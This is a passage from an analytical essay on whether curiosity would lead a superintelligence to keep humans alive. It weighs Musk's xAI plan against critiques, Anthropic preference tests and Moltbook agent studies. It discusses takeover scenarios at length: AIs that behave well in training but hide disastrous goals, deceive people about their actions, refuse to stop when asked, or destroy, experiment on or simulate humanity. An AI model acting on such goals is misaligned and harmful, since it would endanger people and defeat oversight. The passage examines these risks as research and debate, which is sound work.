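He also worries about what a bored superintelligence might do. People have blamed boredom for forest fires, the theft of a tank and even mass murder, so he suggests that a confined AI would need entertainment. But his functional account supports the idea that boredom alerts an agent and pushes it to do something else much better than it supports the idea that boredom leads to destructive behavior. What a bored agent does depends on its other desires and on what is within reach. An AI that found people dull might turn to number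 theory, which is close to what Schmidhuber expects.

### Things people love because they know them

The obvious objection to premise 2 from human experience is that people love many things they know by heart. A widower plays the record from his wedding every anniversary, and a child who can recite a picture book asks for it again at bedtime.

Schmidhuber says that a listener should not choose a song he has just heard ten times in a row, because it has become too predictable. He treats a song loved for its memories of a first kiss differently, because that pleasure comes from an external reward and his theory covers only the pleasure of learning. The distinction is fair, but it means the theory explains only one of the reasons people keep returning to things.

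In his account of beauty, a familiar face can stay beautiful after it has become boring. He measures the beauty of something by how briefly the observer can describe it, and its interestingness by how fast that description is getting shorter. But a curious learner is rewarded for interestingness, so an AI with only that drive would have no reason to keep looking at the face.

The New Atlantis objected that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting itself, not any simple equations that might lie behind it. Schmidhuber could reply that people who return to the painting are still finding new patterns. That may be true of some of them, but it's hard to believe of someone who still enjoys a print they have had on the wall for thirty years.

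Schmidhuber's own evidence includes learning to juggle after the age of 25, when he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. But many jugglers carry on for decades after they have stopped improving. Part of the theory has some experimental support. According to Schmidhuber, Baldi and Itti showed in 2005 that a measure of information gain explained certain gaze patterns better than some earlier approaches did. This is evidence about attention, and it does little to explain why people stay married. Schmidhuber also proposed a direct test, in which people would learn to anticipate sequences of events and report how rewarding it felt, to see whether the pleasure peaks when predictions improve fastest and disappears when they are perfect.

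People also differ from an ideal curious learner in how they treat time. Looks notes that humans discount future rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward *r* due after *t* days is worth about *r* / (1 + *t*) today. Suppose a viewer of a series can have 10 units of pleasure on Friday or 15 on Saturday. Ten days before Friday, the two are worth 0.91 and 1.25, so she plans to wait. On Friday they are worth 10 and 7.5, and she watches the whole series in one evening. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer experiences that stop them from using up the novelty too quickly.

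Friendship slows people down, since nobody can learn everything about a new friend in an evening. An agent that discounts future rewards exponentially, by the same fraction each day, never reverses its plans just because time has passed, so it doesn't need anyone to slow it down. If it could learn all it wanted about a person from an afternoon with her diaries and medical records, it would see no advantage in getting to know her over thirty years.

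## Whether an AI would be curious about humans

We can use theories of curiosity to predict what a curious learner would study, but a superintelligence might not be curious. Elon Musk wants to make sure that it is, and he founded the AI company xAI in 2023 to build a system that tries to understand the universe. He expects such a system to want humans around because it would find them interesting.

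For curiosity to keep humans and AI coexisting, the AI must want knowledge for its own sake, and its developers must be able to train that desire into it reliably. Humans must also be interesting enough that the AI would preserve them rather than make something else from the same matter.

### Musk's case from 2023 to 2026

In the July 2023 talk that Shin reported, Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes two further reasons Musk gave in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023): Musk said that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and he feared that an AI built to be good could become the opposite.

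Musk gave a longer version of the argument to Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, in a podcast interview that Ma (2026) dated to 5 February 2026. He predicted that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and that humans would eventually have less than 1% of total intelligence and could not expect to be in charge. But he said people could give AI values that lead it to spread intelligence through the universe.

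He thought the goal of understanding the universe would supply those values. An AI with that goal has to be curious and has to exist, so it would want intelligence to grow and last. One of its questions would be "where will humanity go?", and he concluded that it would want humanity to continue and expand.

Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three different aims. Musk replied that understanding the universe includes the other two. He said it takes intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, and that there are different types of intelligence. This might explain why a curious AI would want more minds, but not why any of them should be human. Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe without trying to expand chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that people have at least created reserves for chimpanzees.

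Musk also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to expand human consciousness. That goal is separate from curiosity. If xAI could reliably make Grok care about humanity's future, coexistence would not depend on Grok finding humans interesting.

Patel then asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms. "But we're more interesting than rocks," Musk said. Patel replied that they were less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk agreed that robots would make up most of what colonises the galaxy, but he argued that a few more identical robots would add very little. He said eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how it might evolve.

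Patel suggested that an AI could instead make a million varieties of robot and give them their own star systems while humans stayed on Earth. He asked whether that made Musk a pessimist who hoped AI would keep humans around because they were interesting. Musk said he was being realistic, since nobody could expect to control something vastly more intelligent than humans. Even if Musk's argument is right, humans would live freely only if the AI allowed it.

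### Wanting knowledge for its own sake

Terminal curiosity means wanting knowledge for its own sake, while instrumental curiosity means wanting it only because it serves another goal. A retired teacher who reads about Antarctica for pleasure has terminal curiosity, but a captain who studies a chart of its coast to prepare for a voyage may have only instrumental curiosity.

An AI could have plenty of instrumental curiosity whatever its goals were, because information improves decisions. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to drill a well. Drilling costs £15,000, and water would be worth £50,000 to her, but she has only a 40% chance of finding any. On average drilling gains her £5,000 (0.4 × 50,000 − 15,000), so with no further information she would drill. A survey that revealed for certain whether there was water would let her drill only when it paid. That gains her £14,000 on average (0.4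 × 35,000), so she should be willing to pay up to £9,000 for the survey. In general,

value of information = expected result of deciding with it − expected result of deciding without it

Information has instrumental value only if it could change a decision. Once the farmer has the survey, a second one is worth nothing to her, and the first would have been worthless too if she had already agreed to sell the farm for a fixed price.

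A superintelligence without any love of knowledge might therefore study people closely for a while. If governments could block its plans, it would benefit from predicting how they would react. This would be the kind of interest a burglar takes in when a family goes on holiday. It would end once people could no longer affect the AI's plans, and the AI could bring that about by making them powerless.

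Musk's proposal requires an AI that values curiosity as an end in itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would do so by default. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare curiosity to the determination to win, which human chess players need but chess programs win without. They argue that a superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses and learn about the world without anything like curiosity or fascination.

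Chess programs do without curiosity, but that doesn't mean every AI will. Humans presumably evolved to be curious because knowledge helped them survive, yet they now also enjoy puzzles that don't help them survive, such as crosswords. Training might similarly turn a useful habit of exploring into something an AI values for its own sake, especially if developers reward exploration directly, as Schmidhuber does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might have its own messy collection of urges, but they expect them to be very different from ours.

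Language models also differ from chess programs in that they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people. To predict how a biography or a piece of gossip will continue, a model has to learn what people want to know about one another. Alexander similarly suggests that language models may be well suited to starting from the idea of morality found in human literature. If a model could acquire moral concern that way, it might also acquire an interest in people.

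A model can represent an interest without having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing stamp collector without being interested in stamps. Any interests it does pick up from human writing may not survive the further training that turns it into an assistant. An AI that inherited our interests would also inherit our strong interest in murders, wars and divorces, so its curiosity about humans would not be very reassuring.

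### Whether training could produce the right curiosity

Developers today shape a model partly through reinforcement learning, rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest. Alexander imagines a company that rewards an AI whenever it seems curious. The AI uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's icy moons and passes every test of curiosity. But many goals would lead to the same behaviour, and the company can't be sure which one the AI has acquired.

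A curious AI might want to know as much as possible about every atom in the solar system, giving more weight to facts that humans would find more interesting. An AI with that goal would explore Guatemala and Neptune. Once it was powerful enough, it might also destroy the solar system, because it could then be certain of every fact about the empty space that remained.

A smaller example shows how two such goals can lead to different behaviour. Suppose there are 100 facts to know about a town and two AIs each know 60 of them. One wants to know as many facts as possible, and the other wants to know as large a share of the facts as possible. While neither can alter the town, they will make the same choices, since learning 20 more facts raises the number to 80 and the share to 80%. If they gain the power to demolish buildings, the second AI can raise its share to 100% by flattening the district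 that holds the 40 facts it lacks, because only the 60 facts it knows will remain. A test of their behaviour could have distinguished the two AIs only if it had included a chance to demolish something.

Alexander gives two more examples. An AI might be curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It would explore in training, but later it might forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated. Or its curiosity might track complexity as information theory measures it. Humans are more complex than moon rocks by that measure, but random noise is more complex still, so the AI might eventually replace us with noise.

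That last failure resembles the noisy TV problem, and rewarding compression progress would avoid it. Alexander calls the scenario exaggerated, but he suspects more generally that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very boring satisfies the definition better than anything they would find interesting. Yudkowsky's puzzle boxes with hidden seeds fit that pattern.

These thought experiments show that an AI could behave well in training and still have a disastrous goal, but not how often training would produce such an AI. Alexander says this difficulty is no worse for xAI than for any other company, though he thinks some features of Musk's plan would make it harder to overcome. Companies can practise on AIs that follow orders because customers want them now, but it is unclear how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. A mistake would also be harder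 to correct. Someone whose AI follows orders can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop, but an AI that cares only about satisfying its curiosity has no reason to stop when asked.

Musk told Patel that his proposal offered only probabilities, but that trying was better than not trying. He argued that "reality is the best verifier", since an AI that gets its physics wrong will design rockets that blow up. Patel replied that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done. We can infer from a working rocket that the AI understands combustion, but not why it built the rocket or whether it has any interest in the passengers.

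Patel made a related point about physicists who worked for the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. They were excellent at discovering truths about nature, yet nobody would want their governments to have become more powerful. Musk said that scientists trapped in a system will do their physics within it. That may excuse some of them, but it also implies that good physics can serve almost any purpose.

Musk's more promising suggestion was to build tools like a programmer's debugger, which would trace a model's mistake or attempted deception back to particular artificial neurons and to the stage of training that caused it. People could then examine an AI's reasons instead of relying on its behaviour, as the problem requires. But the tools would need to distinguish between goals as similar as those of the two AIs in the town, and to do so before either AI could demolish anything.

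### Other uses for the same matter

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives such as rocks, while an AI that maximises something will look for the best option. Mowshowitz doubts that leaving humans alone and seeing what happens would be the best way to get interesting results from the universe.

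*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even an AI that found humans interesting would inevitably have far more interesting uses for our matter and energy. Such an AI could build minds to study, and for almost any values it had, the most fascinating minds it could build would not be human. Alexander wonders whether intelligent lizard-people would be more interesting than humans, and suspects an AI would think so after studying humans for a thousand years.

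Musk replied to Patel that eliminating humanity would gain an AI very little and that humans add variety. The first claim is plausible for an AI that has spread beyond Earth. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that already collected the rest would gain almost nothing by taking Earth's share.

The claim about variety is weaker. Mowshowitz asks why an AI that valued differences wouldn't make its robots different from one another. Musk is right that one more identical robot would teach an AI very little. But humans should be compared with the most interesting new thing the AI could make from the same material, which might be a kind of mind that has never existed.

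Humans don't have to come first in that comparison, though. Suppose an AI has 1,000 planets and ranks everything it could do with one by how much it would learn. If leaving humans on a planet ranks 300th, humans get a planet, but they wouldn't if the AI had only 100. They would also lose their planet if the AI thought of 701 better projects, or if it learned so much about humans that keeping them fell below 1,000th.

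Musk's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that can spread through the galaxy than for one that has only Earth, where its power stations and factories would compete with people for land. Any AI that people build will probably start on Earth, so humans would have to survive the period before it spread to benefit from the abundance Musk describes.

An AI might also be able to keep information about humans without keeping humans alive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if it valued its own history, it might preserve human brains or store a record of how our atoms were arranged. Such a record would not show what people would have done next, which is what Musk expects the AI to want to see. To learn that without living people, the AI would have to simulate them. Chaos and imperfect measurements would prevent a simulation from reproducing exactly what living humans would have done, but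 an approximate one might satisfy an AI interested in how civilisations generally develop.

Mowshowitz raises the more basic problem that Musk starts with an AI that wants to understand the universe and ends with one that wants interesting things to observe. For the first AI, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". It is like someone who follows a football match only to learn the final score, and who gets the answer early if the referee abandons the match at half-time and lets the result stand. Musk's argument depends on an AI more like a spectator who came to watch and would be disappointed, but "understand the universe" sounds more like an instruction to the person who only wants the score.

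### What current AI systems choose to do

Researchers can't observe a superintelligence, but they can test what current models do when given a choice. Anthropic reports some of these tests in its system cards, which describe how its Claude models behaved before release or during limited use.

In May 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and rated the tasks based on its choices. The model avoided harmful tasks, 87.2% of which rated below options such as doing nothing. It liked being free to choose what to do and slightly preferred easier tasks. It showed no consistent preference between topics such as science and the humanities, so the test didn't suggest a special interest in human affairs.

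Anthropic ran a larger version, with 3,600 tasks, on Claude Mythos Preview for a system card in April 2026. The model preferred difficult tasks, more strongly than the three other Claude models tested, and the difficult tasks also tended to be novel (a correlation of 0.76). It liked inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology as much as it liked inventing languages. The language task became much less appealing to it when the researchers reduced the task to writing a simple vocabulary list. In one case, the model chose to develop an art experience about how a non-human animal senses the world instead of developing a cheap water filter, which it considered more useful but less captivating.

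A preference for hard and novel problems looks somewhat like curiosity, but not curiosity about humans in particular. If a superintelligence had this preference, people would interest it only while they remained hard to understand.

Many of the model's favourite tasks involve people. In one, a drug company employee was deciding whether to expose a manager who had hidden trial results, and in another, a pet owner was worried about an old dog's blood tests. But these people were asking for help, and Anthropic trains its models to be helpful. Helpfulness can't be the whole explanation, because when the model was asked which tasks were most helpful, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with its ranking by preference. Most other rewordings of the question gave correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The test still can't isolate an interest in people, because whether a task concerns people isn't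 among the features Anthropic names in its analysis. The model also loses nothing by choosing one task over another, so the results don't show whether it would give up anything else for the sake of knowledge.

### What models talk about with each other

Anthropic also connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them they were free to pursue whatever they wanted. In 90–100% of conversations, they quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, their use of the word "consciousness" averaged about 96 times per conversation. Many of the conversations ended in spiritual poetry, emoji or silence.

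When Anthropic repeated the exercise with several models for the 2026 system card, the topics had changed. Consciousness dominated 72% of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but fewer than 5% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Half of the Mythos Preview conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about the model's own experience. Half of the Claude Haiku 4.5 conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Human life is not among the leading topics that Anthropic describes.

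We might expect a mind with strong terminal curiosity to use its freedom to investigate something. Some pairs invented a small question or task to pursue together, but they dropped it within a few turns and then repeated themselves or tried to say goodbye. Anthropic describes this as a lack of direction when there is no outside goal.

The set-up would make almost anyone seem self-absorbed, though. The prompt gave the models no subject beyond their own situation, and two copies of one model have the same knowledge, so they had little to learn from each other. A fairer test would be to give them a library, a telescope and the chance to interview people, and see which they used.

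### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, offers evidence from a less controlled setting. Its agents are programs, mostly based on language models, that post and reply with varying amounts of direction from their human owners. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 361,605 posts by 47,379 agents over 23 days. They sorted 733 topics from the English-language posts by whether each concerned AI itself, humans, relations between the two, or something else, such as finance or software.

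| Subject | Share of topics | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Other matters | 73.0% | 62.9% |
| AI itself | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Human society or culture, and relations between AI and humans | 16.7% | 15.8% |

Human society or culture alone accounted for 10.0% of topics, and relations between AI and humans for 6.7%. Humans were a regular subject, but agents wrote more posts about AI. The category with the highest share of posts about humans was lifestyle and wellness, at half, but it made up only 5.4% of all posts and 2.6% of comments.

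Other studies of Moltbook's early days found even more attention to the agents themselves. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found language about identity in 68.1% of distinct messages from the first three and a half days. This is much higher than the table's 21.3% partly because it counts every message containing such language, whatever its main subject. The phrase "my human" appeared in 9.4% of messages, so agents often mentioned people, but the phrase is little evidence of curiosity about them. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the largest topics included agents' identity, memory and introductions to one another, along with formulaic commands for creating digital tokens.

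Much of this activity reflects how people set up the agents. Dube and colleagues examined OpenClaw, the software that runs most of them, and concluded that an agent's posts depend mainly on the text it is given when it writes. That text includes a file describing the agent's identity, instructions on how to behave and whatever the platform is showing it. An agent whose file begins by saying it is an AI agent will tend to write about being one. Copying also inflates the figures, since Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of popular templates. The top 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments in Dube's data, so the shares may reflect a few hundred busy accounts more than AI agents in general.

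### How far the evidence reaches

Training, as much as prompting, limits what we can infer about models' interests from what they discuss. When Moltbook agents describe their own condition, they often express distress about their existence. Dube and colleagues suggest this is because the agents learned language from human accounts of human experience. Human writing also contains many stories in which machines wonder whether they are conscious, so two models that discuss their inner lives may be imitating those stories rather than revealing what interests them.

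Asking models directly is no better. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its own welfare as though it had been trained on how to answer them. If a company trained a model to say that it found people fascinating, the model's answer would be evidence of what the company wanted it to say rather than of its curiosity.

These results lend some support to Alexander's worry about training. Anthropic says the spiritual turn in Claude Opus 4's conversations emerged without intentional training, which suggests that developers don't fully choose what their models are drawn to. Later models largely stopped talking about consciousness, so these tendencies can also change between versions. A superintelligence that started out fascinated by humans might likewise lose that fascination when somebody retrained it or it redesigned itself.

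## What happens to creatures that are found interesting

Even if a superintelligence stayed interested in humans, we wouldn't know how it would treat them. People who love owls may watch them in the wild, keep one in an aviary or collect stuffed ones, and an AI would have a similar range of options with humans.

| What the AI does | Do humans survive? | Do they live freely? |
|---|---|---|
| Observes them without disturbing them | Yes, unless something else kills them | Largely, though they can't refuse to be watched |
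| Experiments on them | Some do, while it needs subjects | No |
| Keeps them in captivity | Yes, while it wants to keep them | No |
| Alters them to make them more interesting | Perhaps, but their descendants may no longer be human | No |
| Replaces them with records or simulations | No, unless a simulated person counts | No |

Musk hopes that an AI would want to see how humanity develops. Even if it did, people would keep running their own lives only if the AI was content to watch without interfering.

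### Experiments and improvements

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answered Musk by pointing out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A geneticist who wants to know what a gene does will breed flies in which it doesn't work and see what goes wrong. She is curious about flies in general, so any individual fly will do. An AI could likewise be curious about humans in general without caring what happens to any particular person.

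Alexander also suggested that an AI might find both flourishing and suffering interesting, and make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Experimenters use control groups because observation alone is a poor way to identify causes. If villages with wells are healthier than villages without them, the wells may be responsible, or richer villages may simply afford both wells and doctors. A researcher can find out by drilling wells in a random half of the villages that lack them and comparing the two halves. An AI that wanted to know what makes people miserable could use the same method.

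Chance events can sometimes take the place of an experiment, as when researchers compare people who won a lottery with people who didn't. But a curious AI might have to wait a long time for the right event. Human researchers who study people accept slower methods partly because laws and ethics committees require it. Those rules exist to protect the subjects, and they often limit what researchers can learn.

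An AI that began by making people happy might later stop. According to Alexander, scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before drowning.

The AI might also be interested in only part of us. Alexander imagines that fingerprints turn out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about people, while their food culture is a boring consequence of a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everybody nutrient sludge. The example is deliberately absurd, but people have done milder versions of this to animals. Breeders who liked flat faces bred pugs to have flatter and flatter ones, and many pugs now struggle to breathe.

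Mowshowitz doubts that people would have a good time if an AI optimised them to be interesting to it, even if they survived. Musk described a similar arrangement in his interview with Patel and Collison. He speculated that we may live in a simulation whose operators switch off boring worlds, and said that they seem to like irony. Such operators would have no particular reason to prefer a contented world to a miserable one, since a world can be interesting because things go wrong in it, as in a television drama.

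### Records and simulations

Alexander doubts that leaving human society intact is an efficient way to study it. He suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations.

For some questions, a few thousand people would be enough. If the AI wanted to know what share of humanity would tell a lie for £100, a random sample of about 9,600 people, or roughly one in 830,000, would usually give the answer to within one percentage point. Other questions need whole societies, because nobody can learn how a currency collapses by examining people one at a time, but even then the AI might need only a few cities.

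The simulations could also be crude. Alexander mentions the residents of the computer game SimCity, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. He doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and thinks the AI wouldn't care.

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, vaporise the inconvenient originals and experiment on simulations until it lost interest. It would then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He admits that his essay is "a bit overdramatic", and he gives no probabilities. But each step follows if the AI does whatever would teach it the most for the least effort, and curiosity alone would give it no reason to hold back.

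Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI that values humans as part of its own history might store brains or records of atoms, and occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting. An interest in history doesn't require anyone to stay alive. The eruption that buried Pompeii, for example, is a large part of why archaeologists find the city fascinating.

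Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know of in which humanity goes on living. An AI keeps records of the humans it has killed, spreads through space and meets aliens who have their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the people in this "alien zoo" could then debate whether everyone had really died.

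Philosophers disagree about whether a perfect copy of someone would be the same person. Even if it would, the copies would not be free, because whoever owned the computer could pause, edit or delete them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this would be a happy outcome, and they mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone.

### Reasons to leave people alone

A curious AI would also have reason to be careful about interfering with humans. An anthropologist who hands out steel axes in a village can no longer study how its people managed without them. Similarly, an AI would have to leave humans alone to learn how they behave on their own.

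That is a good reason to leave some people alone, but not everyone. An AI could leave one island untouched as a control group and experiment on the rest of the world.

An AI might also keep the originals because a copy can leave out something nobody knew was important. An archivist who photographs old letters in black and white loses the colour of the ink, which a later historian might need to date them. Physical limits may rule out exact copies of people, so an AI that knew its theory of humans was incomplete would have reason to keep the humans. But this is a stronger reason to preserve people's bodies than to keep them alive. Collectors who had never heard of DNA preserved animal skins from which biologists later recovered it, but they had shot many of the animals.

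Extinction is also very hard to undo. According to *De-Extinction*, most efforts to bring back lost species aim to create proxies, living animals that could fill the extinct species' ecological role. A proxy for the passenger pigeon might scatter seeds as the original did, but a biologist couldn't rely on it to show how passenger pigeons behaved.

A calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose an AI would learn 10 units by taking humanity apart, while leaving humanity alone would have a 25% chance of teaching it 30 units and otherwise would teach it nothing. If the AI had to make a final choice today, it would take humanity apart, because leaving humanity alone would teach it only 7.5 units on average (0.25 × 30). But it could watch until it found out whether humans were worth watching, and take them apart only if they weren't. That would teach it 15 units on average (0.25 ×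 30 + 0.75 × 10), so it would do better to wait.

Being able to change its mind later is therefore worth five units to the AI. If it would lose more than that by waiting, for instance because it needed the land for something else, it would not wait. In three cases out of four, it would still destroy humanity after waiting. Because destroying humanity is irreversible, a curious AI has a reason to put it off while it is unsure what it would lose.

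### The zoo hypothesis

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the best-known example of a powerful observer that leaves people alone, the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be common in the universe and has set us aside in a wilderness area or zoo. He wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens although the galaxy seems old and large enough to contain many civilisations. As a thought experiment, we can apply his idea to AI and ask what would have to be true for such an arrangement to work.

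We can't confirm that anybody has ever made such an arrangement. Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015) quotes Ball's prediction that we will never find the aliens, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to hide. But we would also find no aliens if none existed, so finding none is not evidence for the zoo. *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) reports the novelist James Cambias's objection that a civilisation able to run a zoo across interstellar distances could not hide its own star system. If he is right, the hypothesis is easier to test than Ball thought, and our failure to find aliens counts against it.

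The motive is just as uncertain. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) describes several versions that Ball discussed. The aliens might forbid all visits to Earth, let a few scientists study us discreetly, meddle occasionally, or treat the whole planet as a laboratory experiment. The goal in every version is knowledge, so even if we knew that an observer wanted only to learn about us, we couldn't tell whether we were in a nature reserve or a laboratory.

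The zoo hypothesis also requires every civilisation to keep to an agreement not to contact us. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011) notes that a single civilisation could break such an agreement, and that reaching one becomes less likely as the number of civilisations grows. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) adds that one message or spacecraft would be enough to break it.

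The same problem would arise with many AIs. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 99% chance of leaving humans alone, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 37%. Real AIs might not be independent, since copies of one model could all make the same choice.

Forgan says a dominant first civilisation would make agreement much easier by guiding later ones towards its own standards. The first superintelligence might similarly stop later ones from harming people. But Forgan's first civilisation would have to last an extremely long time, and a superintelligence that protected us out of curiosity would have to stay curious for as long as other AIs threatened us.

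An AI would also start in a different position from Ball's aliens, who found a planet that had developed without them and only had to stay away. An AI that people built would already be answering their questions and using their electricity. It would have to withdraw from their lives before it could observe them undisturbed, and by then it would already have changed them.

People in a perfect zoo would run their own affairs and come close to living freely, but the zoo would still have drawbacks for them. An observer who never interferes would watch a plague without sending a vaccine. Nobody would have asked the people inside whether they wanted contact, and Cambias thinks it arrogant to impose such a policy without considering what the observed species wants.

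### Chimpanzees and other favourites

Musk's example of a powerful species sparing a weaker one is humans and chimpanzees. When he announced a planned AI called TruthGPT on American television, he said people could hunt down every chimpanzee but are "actually glad that they exist" and aspire to protect their habitats (quoted in Man of Many). He made the comparison again in 2026, when he brought up chimpanzee reserves with Patel.

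Musk had once used the same comparison as a warning. Business Insider's *Elon Musk believes AI could turn humans into an endangered species* (2018) covers an interview in which he said that humans pushed other primates into very small habitats after becoming much smarter than them. In Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he compares even the jungles where apes still live to "big cages" and calls this one possible outcome for humans.

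The figures fit the warning better. According to Re:wild's *The world's 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025*, 466 of the 721 known species and subspecies of primate, about 64%, are now threatened with extinction. They include all the great apes, among them all four kinds of chimpanzee. Fewer than 250 adult Cross River gorillas remain. Mongabay's *New list of primates in peril aims to focus attention* (2025) reports that more than two in five primates were endangered or critically endangered, the two most serious categories, in 2023.

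Chimpanzees might not be interesting enough to people, but even the animals that the Western public likes most were nearly all threatened in a 2018 study. *The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals* (Courchamp, Jaric and colleagues, 2018) identified these animals using an online survey of 4,522 people, a questionnaire for 224 schoolchildren, the animals on zoo websites and the animals on the covers of Disney and Pixar films. The top ten were the tiger, lion, elephant, giraffe, leopard, panda, cheetah, polar bear, grey wolf and gorilla. These names cover 13 species, and all except the grey wolf were threatened.

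Tiger numbers had fallen by over 55% in 20 years, and African lion numbers by 54% in 30 years. On average, only about 41% of the animals' remaining range lay in protected areas. Direct killing was one of the main threats, which surprised the researchers, given how much people like these animals.

Courchamp and colleagues suspect that people see so many images of these animals that they don't realise the animals are in danger, though they concede that this would be hard to prove. For a week, 42 volunteers in France noted every picture, toy and logo they saw of the ten animals, and each saw an average of 4.4 lions a day. At that rate, a person sees two to three times as many images of lions in a year as there are wild lions in West Africa. When the researchers asked 96 students in Los Angeles which of the animals were threatened, about half of the answers were wrong.

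A superintelligence would presumably not make that mistake, since it could count us. But a child can satisfy an interest in lions with a toy lion, and an AI might likewise satisfy its interest in humans with simulated ones.

### How far the comparison holds

These figures show that a powerful species can endanger an animal it finds fascinating, though the fascination may still help protect the animal. The ten favourites are all large mammals that need a lot of space, so they might have been in danger whatever people thought of them. A fair test would compare them with equally large animals that people find dull, which Courchamp and colleagues didn't do.

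Other evidence suggests that appeal helps. *Don't Demean "Invasives"* cites the ecologist Hugh Possingham's estimate that about 20,000 species urgently need protection but conservation money and effort go to only about 80 "celebrity species". Panda numbers were rising in 2018, though fewer than 2,000 were left. In Mongabay's *Top 25 most threatened primates highlighted in new report urging action* (2025), the primatologist Russell Mittermeier says that listing a primate among the 25 most endangered has often led to new protected areas and more funding. He heads the group that helps to compile the list, so he has a stake in its success but is also well placed to know.

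People can find an animal appealing without being curious about it, however. Albert, Luque and Courchamp (2018), in *The twenty most charismatic species*, asked people whether they associated each animal with being rare, endangered, beautiful, cute, impressive or dangerous, but not whether there was more to learn from it. The animals that scientists study most intensively include mice and fruit flies, and both are thriving. That supports the idea that curiosity can keep a species going, but laboratory mice are caged and experimented on, and few people would want to live that way.

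The comparison between humans and a superintelligence also fails because humanity doesn't act as one agent. IUCN's *Primates in peril* attributes the threat to primates to hunters who kill them for meat, traders who capture them alive, and loggers, farmers and developers who destroy their habitat. Most of these people don't admire chimpanzees. A primatologist in Leipzig may care intensely about a forest in Cameroon but have no power over the company cutting it down.

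A superintelligence that controlled everything would not have this problem, because nobody else could clear the forest. The primate figures may overstate the danger in this respect. But a single agent can also work against itself, as a government does when it pays for a reserve and then builds a road through it. If an AI was curious about humans but also wanted their land for power stations, their fate would depend on how strong its curiosity was compared with its other aims. If there were many AIs with different aims, humans' situation would be much more like that of chimpanzees today.

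Animals in even a well-run reserve have no say over its boundaries. When Patel asked whether protected zones were the best that humans could hope for, Musk said Grok would care about expanding human civilisation. He said the closest picture of a good future was probably Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in great comfort alongside far more intelligent machines. Mowshowitz replies that, with rare exceptions, the human characters' lives make no difference to anything, which he considers fairly dystopian.

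### The kind of interest that would protect people

An AI interested in how people live when they make their own decisions would have to leave them free. But if this interest were only ordinary curiosity, it would still offer limited protection. The AI might need only one small free community, and it would have no further use for that community once it had learned enough.

People would be much safer if the AI wanted humans to survive and run their own lives whether or not it learned anything from them. A mother may want her grown-up son to run his own life even when she can predict his mistakes. Her wish is closer to a value than to curiosity. An AI with a similar wish would have no reason to run experiments that destroy people, and it would not accept a simulation as a substitute for them, however accurate.

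Musk's remark that people are glad chimpanzees exist also describes a value, since people can be glad of chimpanzees without learning anything from them. But people can be glad that a gorilla exists and still keep it in a zoo. To keep humans free, an AI would have to care whether they make their own decisions as well as whether they exist.

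## What happens if a superintelligence is indifferent to humans

Suppose a superintelligence has learned all it wants to know about humans, gains nothing from them and has no wish for them to survive. Schmidhuber expects indifferent AIs of this kind to move into space and leave people alone, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to use up the Earth and kill everyone as a side effect. Neither prediction involves malice, but they differ on how much of what humans need an indifferent AI would take.

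### Schmidhuber's departing AIs

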